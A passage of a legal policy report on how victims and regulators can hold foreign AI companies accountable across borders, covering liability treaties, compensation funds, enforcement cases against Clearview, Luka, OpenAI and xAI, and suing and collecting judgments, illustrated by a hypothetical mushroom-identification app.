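The model supplier looks like a better choice, at least for the largest models, because there are few such suppliers, they are rich, and they could buy insurance. But channelling liability to the supplier would free the product's maker from it and give the maker less reason to be careful. This would strengthen the usual objections to making a supplier pay, such as that the maker may have removed the model's safeguards.

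Assigning all claims to a single court is also harder for AI than for nuclear accidents, because a reactor has a fixed location. If a model on a server in Ohio gives an answer through a Singaporean app to someone in Germany, the accident could be said to have happened in any of the three countries. A treaty could choose the place of injury, which would suit victims, but a faulty model might then lead to cases in 60 countries, and the advantage of a single court would be lost.

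The cap on liability also has a weaker justification for AI. In the 1950s American companies didn't want to build reactors, because one accident could bankrupt them and no insurer would cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee to persuade them. Companies don't need persuading to build AI, and a cap would let them keep the profits while passing the worst losses to the victims.

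Public funds face a similar objection. According to Tran, many scholars support paying victims of AI without proof of fault, but far fewer want the state to provide the money. Private companies develop most AI for profit, and a government guarantee could make them careless. The case for public money is stronger when a government deploys the system itself or has worked closely with the developer. A levy on the companies would avoid most of this problem. Since 1975, American reactor operators have had to share the cost if damage from an accident at any one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. This gives each operator a reason to care how the others behave.

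A treaty protects people only if their own government and their neighbours' governments have joined. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear convention when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. It paid foreigners nothing, and West Germany compensated its own farmers for contaminated crops. China, the second-largest AI power, runs reactors outside both conventions. Tran expects rivalry between China and the United States to make agreement on AI even harder.

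The nuclear model therefore suits only rare disasters that one supplier's AI model causes in many countries at once, such as a cyberattack by runaway agents on several countries' hospitals. In that case, the victims have no contract with anyone involved, the supplier ran the model itself, and the damage could exceed what even a large company can pay.

### Funds for ordinary injuries

Most injuries from AI products will be much smaller, and other schemes offer better models for them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Covax, which supplied vaccines to poorer countries, set up a fund for people who suffered serious side effects. Claimants applied to one office and did not have to prove that the manufacturer had done anything wrong. Tran stresses that the fund covered people even in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts.

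A fund still has to decide what caused the harm. For a vaccine, doctors can check a short list of known reactions. For AI, the administrators would need to know what the product told the claimant and whether she relied on it, so companies would have to keep records and hand them over. A poisoning with a saved chat log would be among the simplest claims to assess. Harms such as a biased loan decision or a slow loss of trust in the news would be too diffuse for a fund like this.

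Motor insurance may be the most practical model. Under the Green Card system, which began in Europe around 1950, someone injured by a Turkish lorry in Germany can claim from an office there, which recovers the money from the lorry's insurer. The system works because foreign drivers have to be insured. An app store could check that a foreign product is insured before listing it, as border guards once checked for green cards. Insurers would have to agree to cover the risk. Some have begun to sell policies for losses from chatbots' mistakes, but cover for every small app could be expensive until insurers have more experience of claims.

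### The Council of Europe's convention

The only binding treaty on AI so far does much less. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires each country to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. It must ensure that people can complain to an authority and that those affected can get enough information to contest a decision that relied on AI.

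The article requires a remedy only as far as a country's international obligations already do, and the remedy must fit that country's legal system. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country chooses whether to apply the convention's duties or deal with the risks in some other way. The convention creates no court or fund, and it has no rule on which country must help when the company and the victim are in different countries.

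The Council of Europe's convention on AI takes effect once five parties have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's members. By autumn 2025 the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had all signed, but nobody had ratified it. Neither China nor Singapore took part in the negotiations.

### Countries with little leverage

The EU can get foreign companies to comply because they want access to its 450 million customers. Paraguay or Malawi cannot count on that, because a company that ignores a small country's regulator risks losing only a market it may hardly miss. People in small countries therefore depend more than Europeans do on the company's home state to hold it accountable, or on an international scheme that doesn't yet exist.

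They may also find it harder to show that a product harmed them. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. It found no fully published independent audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By contrast, Britain had 524 firms selling AI checks and related services in 2024.

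The researchers blame money more than a lack of skill, saying that nobody with power over these systems has to check them and nobody pays for the checks. They want development banks and charities, which finance many of the systems, to make an independent audit a condition of funding. They work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they would benefit from this. The proposal is still sensible, because a funder can insist on a condition that a small government could not impose on a foreign supplier. It wouldn't help with apps that people download themselves, since no such funder is involved.

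Local courts can sometimes make up for missing audits. In Buenos Aires, campaigners challenged the facial recognition system the city used to find fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that officials had used it to look up more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. But the city ran the system and had to obey the court, which could not have examined a server in another country so easily.

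An international scheme could also exclude poorer countries. Many could not afford a treaty that required €700 million of insurance and €500 million of public money, as the nuclear rules do. Tran notes that the Vienna Convention gives countries more freedom to set their own amounts, but this leads to arguments about who should pay for whose accidents. Since a few countries earn most of the money from AI, it would be fairer if the companies' home states, or the companies themselves, paid into the fund and victims in any country could claim from it. Those home states would have to agree to a treaty that mostly costs them money, which is the main reason to doubt that it will happen soon.

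### The mushroom app

Singapore could do more about the app than Germany could, but it has mostly preferred voluntary guidelines for AI, so the maker may not have broken any rule there when its app gave a wrong answer. Singapore's data protection regulator would have clearer grounds to act if the maker had mishandled customers' photos and locations. A German authority can ask Singapore for help, but one injured customer in Germany may not be a priority there.

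The United States could stop the app by cutting off foreign access to the model, as it did with Anthropic's, but it is unlikely to do so over a wrong answer about a mushroom. If it cut off access for another reason, the app would stop working during a guided walk, and neither the retailer nor the maker could do much about it. The SAFE AI Act would probably not help the customer even if Congress extended it to injuries abroad, because the draft covers what models do to third parties, and she was using the app herself when it gave her the wrong answer. The Council of Europe's convention gives her no claim against a private company either.

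An insurance scheme like the Green Card would suit her best. She would take her medical bills and the chat log to an office in Germany, which would look for the maker and its insurer. Under a nuclear-style treaty, her position would depend on which company counted as the operator and where the accident had happened. Under a treaty that defined the operator as the supplier and the place of the accident as the location of its servers, she would have a solvent defendant but would have to sue in a court thousands of kilometres away.

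In the open-weight variant, the US government has almost no control left. In the own-brand variant, Germany is the home state of the retailer that sells the app. German authorities can inspect the retailer's records, question its managers and seize its assets, and the customer needs no treaty to pursue a claim against it.

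## Can regulators enforce orders against AI companies abroad?

When a company's home state won't act and no treaty applies, the regulator in the user's country has to enforce its own orders. Several AI companies have changed their products for regulators who had little or nothing to seize. Fines are harder to enforce. Sceptics argue that a law covering a foreign company means little unless the regulator can seize something the company owns, and they are largely right about fines.

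### Why courts don't collect foreign fines

If Italy's data protection authority fined a company in New York and the company didn't pay, Italian officials could take the money from any bank account the company had in Milan. They would need an American court's help to take it from an account in New York, and the court would almost certainly refuse. In *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". English and Singaporean courts follow the same rule. Courts in Germany and most of continental Europe reach a similar result, because their rules for recognising foreign judgments cover only civil and commercial cases.

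The usual justification for courts refusing to collect foreign fines is that a fine is an exercise of government power, which a state has only in its own territory. If courts collected these fines, they would have to enforce every government's policies or decide which ones deserved enforcement. A German court that collected a privacy fine for Singapore might then be asked to collect a fine that another government had imposed on an exile for criticising it. But the refusal also protects companies whose conduct is illegal in both countries. Governments can agree to collect each other's fines, as EU members do for some penalties, but the EU has no such agreement with the United States or Singapore on data protection.

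American courts treat compensation differently from fines. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), they may enforce a foreign judgment if the purpose of the law behind it is to give an injured person a remedy rather than to punish a wrong against the public. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied this distinction to €2 million that a French court had awarded to the owner of rights in photographs of Picasso's works. The French court had meant the payment to make a publisher obey an order, but the American judges did not treat it as a fine because the money went to the owner and not to the French state.

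A regulator's order to stop doing something is no easier to enforce abroad than a fine. A foreign counterpart can sometimes help gather evidence. Since 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission has been able to investigate on behalf of foreign agencies if the conduct resembles something American consumer law forbids, but it does not collect their fines.

### What a regulator can do at home

A regulator doesn't need a foreign court to enforce an order if the company has property in the regulator's own country. The regulator may be able to fine a local subsidiary directly, or seize the parent company's shares in that subsidiary.

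Brazil's Supreme Court went further in 2024, after X ignored orders to remove accounts and closed its Brazilian office. The court froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controlled, and ordered internet providers to block X. After about five weeks, X had removed the accounts, named a local representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines. Freezing Starlink's accounts is hard to justify, since Starlink was a separate company with other shareholders, and the block alone might have been enough to make X comply.

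Regulators can also act against a company's business partners. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the media regulator Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with a service, or to make internet providers block it. But payment companies can only cut off income that passes through them, and a block only keeps people in the country away from a service, without stopping a company abroad from collecting data about them.

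Regulators may find it easier to reach a company's directors than its money, because directors travel. French police arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. A month later Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Governments can easily misuse this kind of pressure on individuals. In 2021 Russia threatened to prosecute Google's and Apple's local staff over an opposition voting app, and both companies removed it.

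A company may also obey because it wants to keep its customers in the country, wherever its money is. The strength of this incentive depends on how much the market is worth to the company.

### Clearview AI

None of this has worked against Clearview AI, a New York face-search company whose main customers are police forces. Its database reportedly holds more than 60 billion images, according to Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations*.

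Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed its order. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. With a British fine of £7.5 million, the fines total roughly €100 million, as PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* also reports. According to CyberInsider, Clearview appealed only in Britain. It did not pay the other fines or stop processing Europeans' data.

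Clearview argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. This argument is legally weak because the GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Clearview's chief legal officer also called the Dutch decision unenforceable, which has so far been correct.

Authorities have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using the tool. Such fines may stop European police from using Clearview, but American police can still use it to search for Swedes' faces.

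#### The British appeal

In Britain, Clearview has disputed jurisdiction for years, and the courts have not decided whether it broke the rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, issued a fine and a deletion order against Clearview in May 2022. Clearview appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal ruled in its favour in October 2023. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found Clearview's activities within the law's territorial scope. However, it found that they were not the kind of activity the law regulates, because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies.

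The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. It held that a private company does not escape the law by selling to foreign governments. It also held that Clearview's work can "relate to" monitoring even when a client does the monitoring, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. The case then had to return to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified.

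Before that could happen, Clearview got permission to appeal again, according to a December update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026, and there was no sign of a judgment by early December. As Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains, the judges have to consider three questions:

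- Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in Britain?
- If it doesn't, does its work relate to monitoring by its clients?
- If so, is that work exempt because the clients are foreign states?

Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, argues that if the answer to the first question is yes, Clearview must lose because it claims no exemption for its own monitoring. Clearview replies that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

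The Upper Tribunal's reading is more convincing than Clearview's, under which any company could avoid British privacy law by selling people's data only to foreign governments. Clearview does have a point that deleting the photos would take a tool away from American police, whose work Britain has no authority to regulate. Even if the ICO wins every remaining stage, American courts won't enforce its fine.

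#### The criminal complaint

On 28 October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Some breaches of data protection law are crimes in Austria, punishable by up to a year in prison. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes that executives could be personally liable. Prosecutors have to decide whether to charge anyone, although PPC Land's headline refers to "charges".

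A conviction probably wouldn't put anyone in an Austrian prison soon, because countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a serious crime in both places, and Clearview's business is largely legal in the United States. But an arrest warrant could make it risky for Clearview's executives to visit Europe, which €100 million in unpaid fines has not done.

Americans have got further by suing Clearview themselves. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to give most private businesses in the United States access to its database. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in the database a claim to 23% of the company's value. The sceptics' argument fits Clearview very well, since the company made concessions only where courts had power over it.

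### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, got quicker results from two other American companies. One was Luka, the San Francisco maker of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, mainly because of the risks to children. Luka replied a month later that it had blocked access to its app and website from Italy immediately after the order.

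According to the final decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante agreed in June 2023 to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions, which included checking users' ages and stopping children from trying again with a different date of birth. Luka reported in July that it had met the conditions. The Garante later used Luka's letter about blocking Italy as evidence that Luka had been offering Replika there and that the GDPR therefore applied.

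Luka also said that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. Luka gave no company name or address for it, and the Garante rejected the claim.

Luka did make changes, but they were incomplete. In 2025 the Garante found that a child could enter a false date of birth, correct it after registering and keep the account. The 24-hour wait before a second attempt to register didn't work in a browser's private mode. The Garante ordered Luka to fix these faults and fined it €5 million for its conduct before February 2023. Luka appealed, and neither side has announced a result.

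On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. Within weeks, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of having data used for training and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ChatGPT returned to Italy in late April.

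In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month publicity campaign about personal data. A court in Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the same court annulled the whole decision.

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), concerns only which authority should have decided the case. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with that country's authority. In February 2024 the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before then. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, and held that the Garante had to pass the case to Ireland unless it had already made its final decision.

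The judge never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the judge's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT launched. The judge's rule is simple and keeps two authorities from deciding the same case, but it also lets a company change its regulator halfway through an investigation.

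If the fine had been upheld, Italy could have used the guarantee to collect it from a bank or insurer, so OpenAI's location abroad was not why the fine failed.

### Fines in Ireland

Ireland's data protection authority supervises most of the largest American technology companies, because they have their European headquarters there. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and appeals can take years. These companies have offices and bank accounts in Dublin, so an unpaid fine doesn't always mean that the authority can't enforce it.

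Appeals can also cancel a fine. In March 2026, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR.

The Irish authority has had more effect when it sought changes in companies' practices instead of fines. In August 2024 it asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop X from using the public posts of people in the EU to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The Cross-Border Data Forum contrasts such results with the lack of lasting fines over generative AI.

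### The response to Grok

Grok also drew the widest international response to an AI product so far. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress women in photos, and it posted the results publicly. xAI, which developed Grok, also owned X.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tool on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines later that week. On 12 January, Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened a separate investigation on 14 January, and X announced the same day that Grok would no longer edit photos on X to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

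The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks by 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after promises of further safeguards. By then the European Commission had opened an investigation under the DSA. On 3 February, French police searched X's Paris office, and prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning.

X made its main concession four days after the first block, while Clearview has held out for more than four years. X had far more to lose because it sold advertising and subscriptions in these countries and had offices in several of them. It could also meet the main demand by restricting one feature, without giving up its business.

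It is impossible to say which government, if any, brought about the fix. California is xAI's home state, newspapers around the world were covering the story, and US senators were asking Apple and Google to remove the apps. The fix was also incomplete, since journalists who tested Grok weeks later could still get it to make sexualised images of real people.

### Outcomes so far

| Company (home) | Authority | Order | Fine | Appeal | Result |
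|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview (US) | Italy, 2022 | Delete data and stop | €20m | None | Did not pay or stop |
| Clearview | Greece, 2022 | Delete data and stop | €20m | None | Did not pay or stop |
| Clearview | France, 2022–23 | Delete data and stop | €25.2m | None | Did not pay or stop |
| Clearview | Netherlands, 2024 | Stop | €30.5m | None | Did not pay or stop |
| Clearview | UK, 2022 | Delete data and stop | £7.5m | Won in 2023, lost in 2025, appealed again | Has not paid |
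| Luka (US) | Italy, 2023 | Stop processing | None | None; suspended on conditions | Left Italy at once, added age checks |
| Luka | Italy, 2025 | Fix age checks and privacy policy | €5m | No result announced | Unclear |
| OpenAI (US) | Italy, 2023 | Stop processing | None | None; lifted within weeks | Added notice, opt-out and age check |
| OpenAI | Italy, 2024 | Run publicity campaign | €15m | Annulled in 2026 | Gave a guarantee, owes nothing |
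| X (US) | Ireland, 2024 | Court application to stop training on EU posts | None | Ended by agreement | Stopped |
| DeepSeek (China) | Italy, 2025 | Stop processing | None | None known | Said EU law did not apply |
| DeepSeek | South Korea, 2025 | Suspension by agreement | None | None | Changed its privacy policy |
| X and xAI (US) | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, 2026 | Block Grok | None | None; lifted within weeks | Restricted image editing, incompletely |

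The table covers only five companies or groups, which journalists and lawyers wrote about because they were famous or defiant. Small foreign app makers that quietly obey or ignore a regulator's letter rarely get reported. A company may also have planned a change before the regulator asked for it. OpenAI, for example, might have added a privacy notice in 2023 anyway, though probably not within weeks.

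Even so, the companies that changed their conduct had users in the country whom they wanted to keep, and they could satisfy the authority at a modest cost. Clearview had no such users, and it says obeying could destroy it.

Whether a company has property in the country seems to matter less when a regulator orders it to change its conduct. Luka could not prove that it had any establishment in Europe, and OpenAI had set up its Irish subsidiary only six days before the Italian order, but both responded quickly. DeepSeek rejected Italy's authority but cooperated with South Korea's regulator, perhaps to get its app back into the app stores.

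Regulatory reach can give an authority legal grounds to block a service, fine its local customers or negotiate the service's return, even when the authority can't collect any money from the company itself. The sceptics therefore underestimate its effect, although they are right about companies that don't need the country's customers or partners.

### The mushroom app

Suppose a German data protection authority finds that the maker in Singapore has kept customers' photos and locations without a valid reason. The maker has no establishment in the EU, so no other country's authority leads the case and the German one can act alone. French and Italian authorities could do the same if the app had users in their countries.

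The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a fine has to be proportionate. The Garante fined Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, only €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. A four-person company that is much less well known would probably get a smaller fine, and a court in Singapore wouldn't collect it. The authority could try to seize money that the app stores owe the maker, but it would probably need Irish help because Apple and Google run most of their European app sales through companies in Ireland.

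An order to delete the locations and stop storing them has a better chance of being obeyed. Unlike Clearview, the maker has German customers, and the app can identify a mushroom without keeping a record of where somebody found it. If Germany brings in a good share of its income, the maker will probably comply, as Luka largely did.

If the maker earns very little in Germany, it may just withdraw the app. That would protect future customers, but the photos and locations it has already collected would stay on its servers, and the authority would have little leverage to get them deleted. The authority should insist on deletion while the maker still wants to operate in Germany, and ask for proof before closing the case.

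The authority could also turn to companies that are easier to reach. It could order the retailer to stop lending out phones with the app on them. In the main version of the example, it could ask the US model supplier what has happened to the photos it received through its API, perhaps with help from the authority in another EU country where the supplier has its European office. In the open-weight variant, the supplier never receives the photos, so asking it about them would achieve nothing.

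In the own-brand variant, the retailer probably decides why and how the app uses customers' data, which makes it the controller. The authority can fine the retailer and collect the money in Germany. But if the photos are on the maker's servers, the retailer still has to get the maker to delete them, and its contract with the maker may matter more than the fine.

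## Can an injured person sue and collect across borders?

Even if a German authority collected a fine from the maker in Singapore, the poisoned customer would get none of it. She has to bring her own claim against the maker, the American model supplier, the German retailer or all three. German courts will probably hear these claims and decide them under German law, but collecting money in Singapore will be much harder.

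### Finding a court in Germany

Suing the retailer is straightforward because Brussels I bis, the EU's regulation on which courts hear civil cases, lets anyone sue a company in the member state where it is based.

The regulation also lets consumers sue some foreign traders in the country where the consumer lives. A customer in Germany can use a German court if she made a contract with the trader for private purposes and the trader directs its business at Germany, even if the trader is outside the EU. In *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice looked for signs that later also mattered under the GDPR, such as the trader's choice of language and currency. A maker that offers its app in the German storefronts, with a German description and prices in euros, should easily meet the test.

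But the consumer rule applies only if the customer has a contract with the company she sues. If she downloaded the app herself and accepted the maker's terms, she probably has one with the maker. The Court of Justice held in *Reliantco* (2020) that the rule then also covers a claim for wrongful harm if that claim is inseparable from the contract. If she used a phone that the retailer lent her, she has no contract with the maker. In either case, she has no contract with the model supplier.

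For claims without a contract, the regulation generally leaves each member state to decide when its courts can hear cases against companies outside the EU. Section 32 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court hear a claim over a wrongful act in its district, and German courts count both the place where the defendant acted and the place of the injury. The customer could therefore sue both the maker and the supplier in the district where she was poisoned. The supplier could object that it delivered its model only to Singapore. German courts have not yet ruled on that objection for an AI model.

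Canadian courts have recently dealt with a similar objection. When news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles, the company replied that it did no business there and had trained its models elsewhere (Meridian Source's *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*). The province's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's challenge on 13 November 2026 (BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026). Eleven days later, Canada's Federal Court struck out a proposed class action by four authors against Meta because Meta had copied their work and trained its Llama models in the United States (Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit*, 2026).

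The two results are compatible. Sookman (2025) points out that in the first Ontario ruling, the court decided only that it could hear the case, not whether Canadian copyright law covers what OpenAI did. An injured person is in a stronger position than the authors because her injury happened in her own country, regardless of where the training took place.

### Which country's law applies

Rome II, another EU regulation, determines which country's law governs most claims for harm outside a contract. For defective products, if the injured person and the defendant live or are based in the same country, that country's law applies. Otherwise the court goes down this list until it finds a country where somebody marketed the product:

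1. the country where the injured person lives;
2. the country where she acquired the product;
3. the country where the injury happened.

The law of the defendant's own country applies instead if the defendant could not reasonably foresee that anyone would market the product, or one of the same type, in the country the list points to. The court can also choose another country's law if the case is clearly much more closely connected with that country. France, Spain, the Netherlands and some other member states use a 1973 convention with different rules.

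Suppose the maker had offered the app only in Singapore, and a German tourist downloaded it there and used it after she got home. Because nobody marketed the app in Germany, the court would apply the law of Singapore, where she acquired it. That would hurt her case. Singapore has no general strict-liability law for defective products, so she would probably have to prove that the maker was careless.

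In the mushroom case, the maker chose to offer its app in Germany, so it can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee the German launch. The supplier has a better argument if its contract barred the maker from using the model in products for the EU. But if the supplier itself sells the same model to German customers, that argument probably fails because of the words "of the same type". Even if the supplier succeeded, it might gain little, because the law of its home state would then apply. In California, for example, courts have imposed strict liability for defective products since 1963.

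Rome II dates from 2007 and doesn't define "product". A court applying it would probably follow the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. It is less clear whether a supplier "markets" a model in Germany when the model is part of another company's app. No court has ruled on either point for AI yet.

### Papers, evidence and cost

The court must formally deliver the claim to each defendant. The Hague Service Convention is a treaty for sending court papers abroad. The United States has belonged to it for decades, and Singapore joined in 2023. The customer will usually need a translation, and delivery can take several months.

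If the maker ignores the lawsuit, the German court can treat her account of the facts as admitted and give a default judgment. She could then win without proving why the app called the mushroom edible. If the maker defends itself, she will need evidence that is probably on its servers. The court can presume a defect if the maker disobeys an order to disclose that evidence, but it cannot send anyone to search an office in Singapore.

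She may find it easier to get evidence from the American supplier, even if she isn't suing it. A US law, section 1782, lets people involved in foreign court cases ask a federal judge to order someone in the judge's district to hand over documents or testify. The judge can refuse, for instance if the request is too broad. A request for the supplier's record of one photo and one answer would be narrow. But the supplier may already have deleted the record, and courts have yet to settle whether section 1782 allows a judge to make it run an old model again for a test.

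In Germany the loser pays the winner's court fees and standard lawyers' fees. If the customer has lost €40,000, she could spend much of that amount on experts in mushrooms and software, and she would not get that money back if the court rejected her claim. Singapore also makes the loser pay, and a judge there can require a claimant who lives abroad to deposit money in advance. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, and many injury lawyers work for a share of any compensation. This lets people sue without savings, but few lawyers would take a small cross-border claim on those terms.

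### Courts and arbitrators named in the terms of use

The maker's terms may require disputes to go to courts in Singapore or to a private arbitrator, but neither clause is likely to stop a German consumer from suing at home. A consumer covered by the home-court rule in Brussels I bis can generally give up the right to sue at home only after the dispute has arisen. German law requires a consumer to sign an arbitration agreement in a document that contains little else, so tapping "I agree" is not enough.

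American law gives companies much more freedom. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld clauses that force consumers into individual arbitration and bar class actions. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate committee that Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, had tried to force her into arbitration over harm to her son, under terms he accepted as a teenager. She also said the company had relied on a clause limiting its liability to $100, which the company denied.

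### Collecting in Europe

If the retailer loses, the customer can have its German bank account seized. She can also enforce a German judgment against the maker's property in any other EU country without first asking a court there to approve it.

This could be very useful against an app maker with no office in Europe. The Irish companies that handle most of Apple's and Google's European app sales pay makers their share of the income. With a German judgment, the customer could ask an Irish court to order those companies to pay her instead. A regulator trying to collect a fine has no such automatic right. But the customer would have to act before the next payment left Ireland, and a small app may earn far less than €40,000 in Europe. Courts have yet to test this route for an AI app.

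The American supplier probably has more money in Europe, but a subsidiary often holds it. A judgment against the American parent doesn't automatically let the customer seize the subsidiary's bank account, though she could seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary. A large supplier that wants to keep doing business in Germany will probably pay the judgment.

### The Hague Judgments Convention

Countries that have joined the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention enforce each other's judgments in civil cases. The convention covers consumer contracts, which an older convention from 2005 does not (HSF Kramer, *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK*, 2025). Singapore belongs only to the 2005 convention.

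The 2019 convention had 33 parties in March 2026, according to Conflict of Laws' *HCCH Monthly Update* (2026). They include Andorra, where the convention took effect in June. Uruguay is the only party outside Europe. The United States signed the convention in 2022 but has not ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*).

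Even if both countries joined, the convention might not help the customer. It excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, as Stephens Scown's *The Hague 2019* notes, so it would not cover a judgment about her stored photos. It also would not have helped the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a bribery scandal, even if he had sued and won.

The convention covers physical injuries, but its text, reproduced in Britain's *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024), requires that the act or omission directly causing the harm took place in the country where the court gave judgment. This condition is hard to apply to AI because it is still unsettled where an AI product "acts". The maker designed the app in Singapore, and the model produced its answer on an American server, but the customer could argue that the harmful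 act was giving her the answer, which happened in Germany. She might do better with a judgment based on her contract with the maker, since the convention also covers contracts for performance in the country of the judgment if the defendant had a substantial connection with that country.

### Collecting in Singapore

Singapore enforces judgments from some countries after a simple registration, but Germany isn't one of them, so the customer would have to rely on older judge-made rules. Under these rules, a Singapore court enforces a final foreign judgment for a fixed sum only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or accepted its court's authority. Selling an app to people in Germany over the internet probably doesn't count as being present there.

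The English case *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) shows how harsh this rule can be. About 200 people exposed to asbestos in a Texas factory won a default judgment for more than $15 million against Cape, an English company whose group supplied the asbestos. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment because Cape had not been present in the United States through its subsidiaries or agents and had not taken part in the case.

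A maker with no property in Europe therefore has a good reason to ignore the German court. If it defended the case on the merits, it would accept the court's authority, and the customer could ask a Singapore court to enforce the judgment. If the maker's terms of use say that consumers can sue in their home courts, she might also argue that it accepted that authority in advance.

The rule protects companies from having to defend themselves in every country where someone uses their product, but it makes little sense for a company that deliberately sells in the country where it is sued. Canada dropped the rule, and since *Beals v. Saldanha* (2003) its courts have enforced foreign judgments if the dispute had a real and substantial connection with the foreign country. If the maker were in Toronto, the customer could probably collect.

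She can avoid the problem by suing in Singapore from the start, since a court there can hear a claim against a local company and seize its property. But she may lose German strict liability. For harm that happened abroad, Singapore's courts normally hold a defendant liable only if it would be liable under both Singapore law and the law of the place where the harm happened, although they can make exceptions. Without an exception, she would have to prove that the maker was careless. The published tests showing that AI tools confuse deadly mushrooms with edible ones would help her prove it.

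### Collecting or suing in the United States

Each American state has its own rules on foreign judgments. Most have adopted a version of a uniform act under which courts enforce final money judgments, except those for taxes or fines. A court must refuse enforcement if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant, and American judges often apply American standards to decide this. If the supplier defended itself on the merits in Germany, it will struggle to contest the German court's jurisdiction in California.

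A separate federal law, the SPEECH Act of 2010, bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet American standards of free speech. That would be another obstacle for someone like the Australian mayor.

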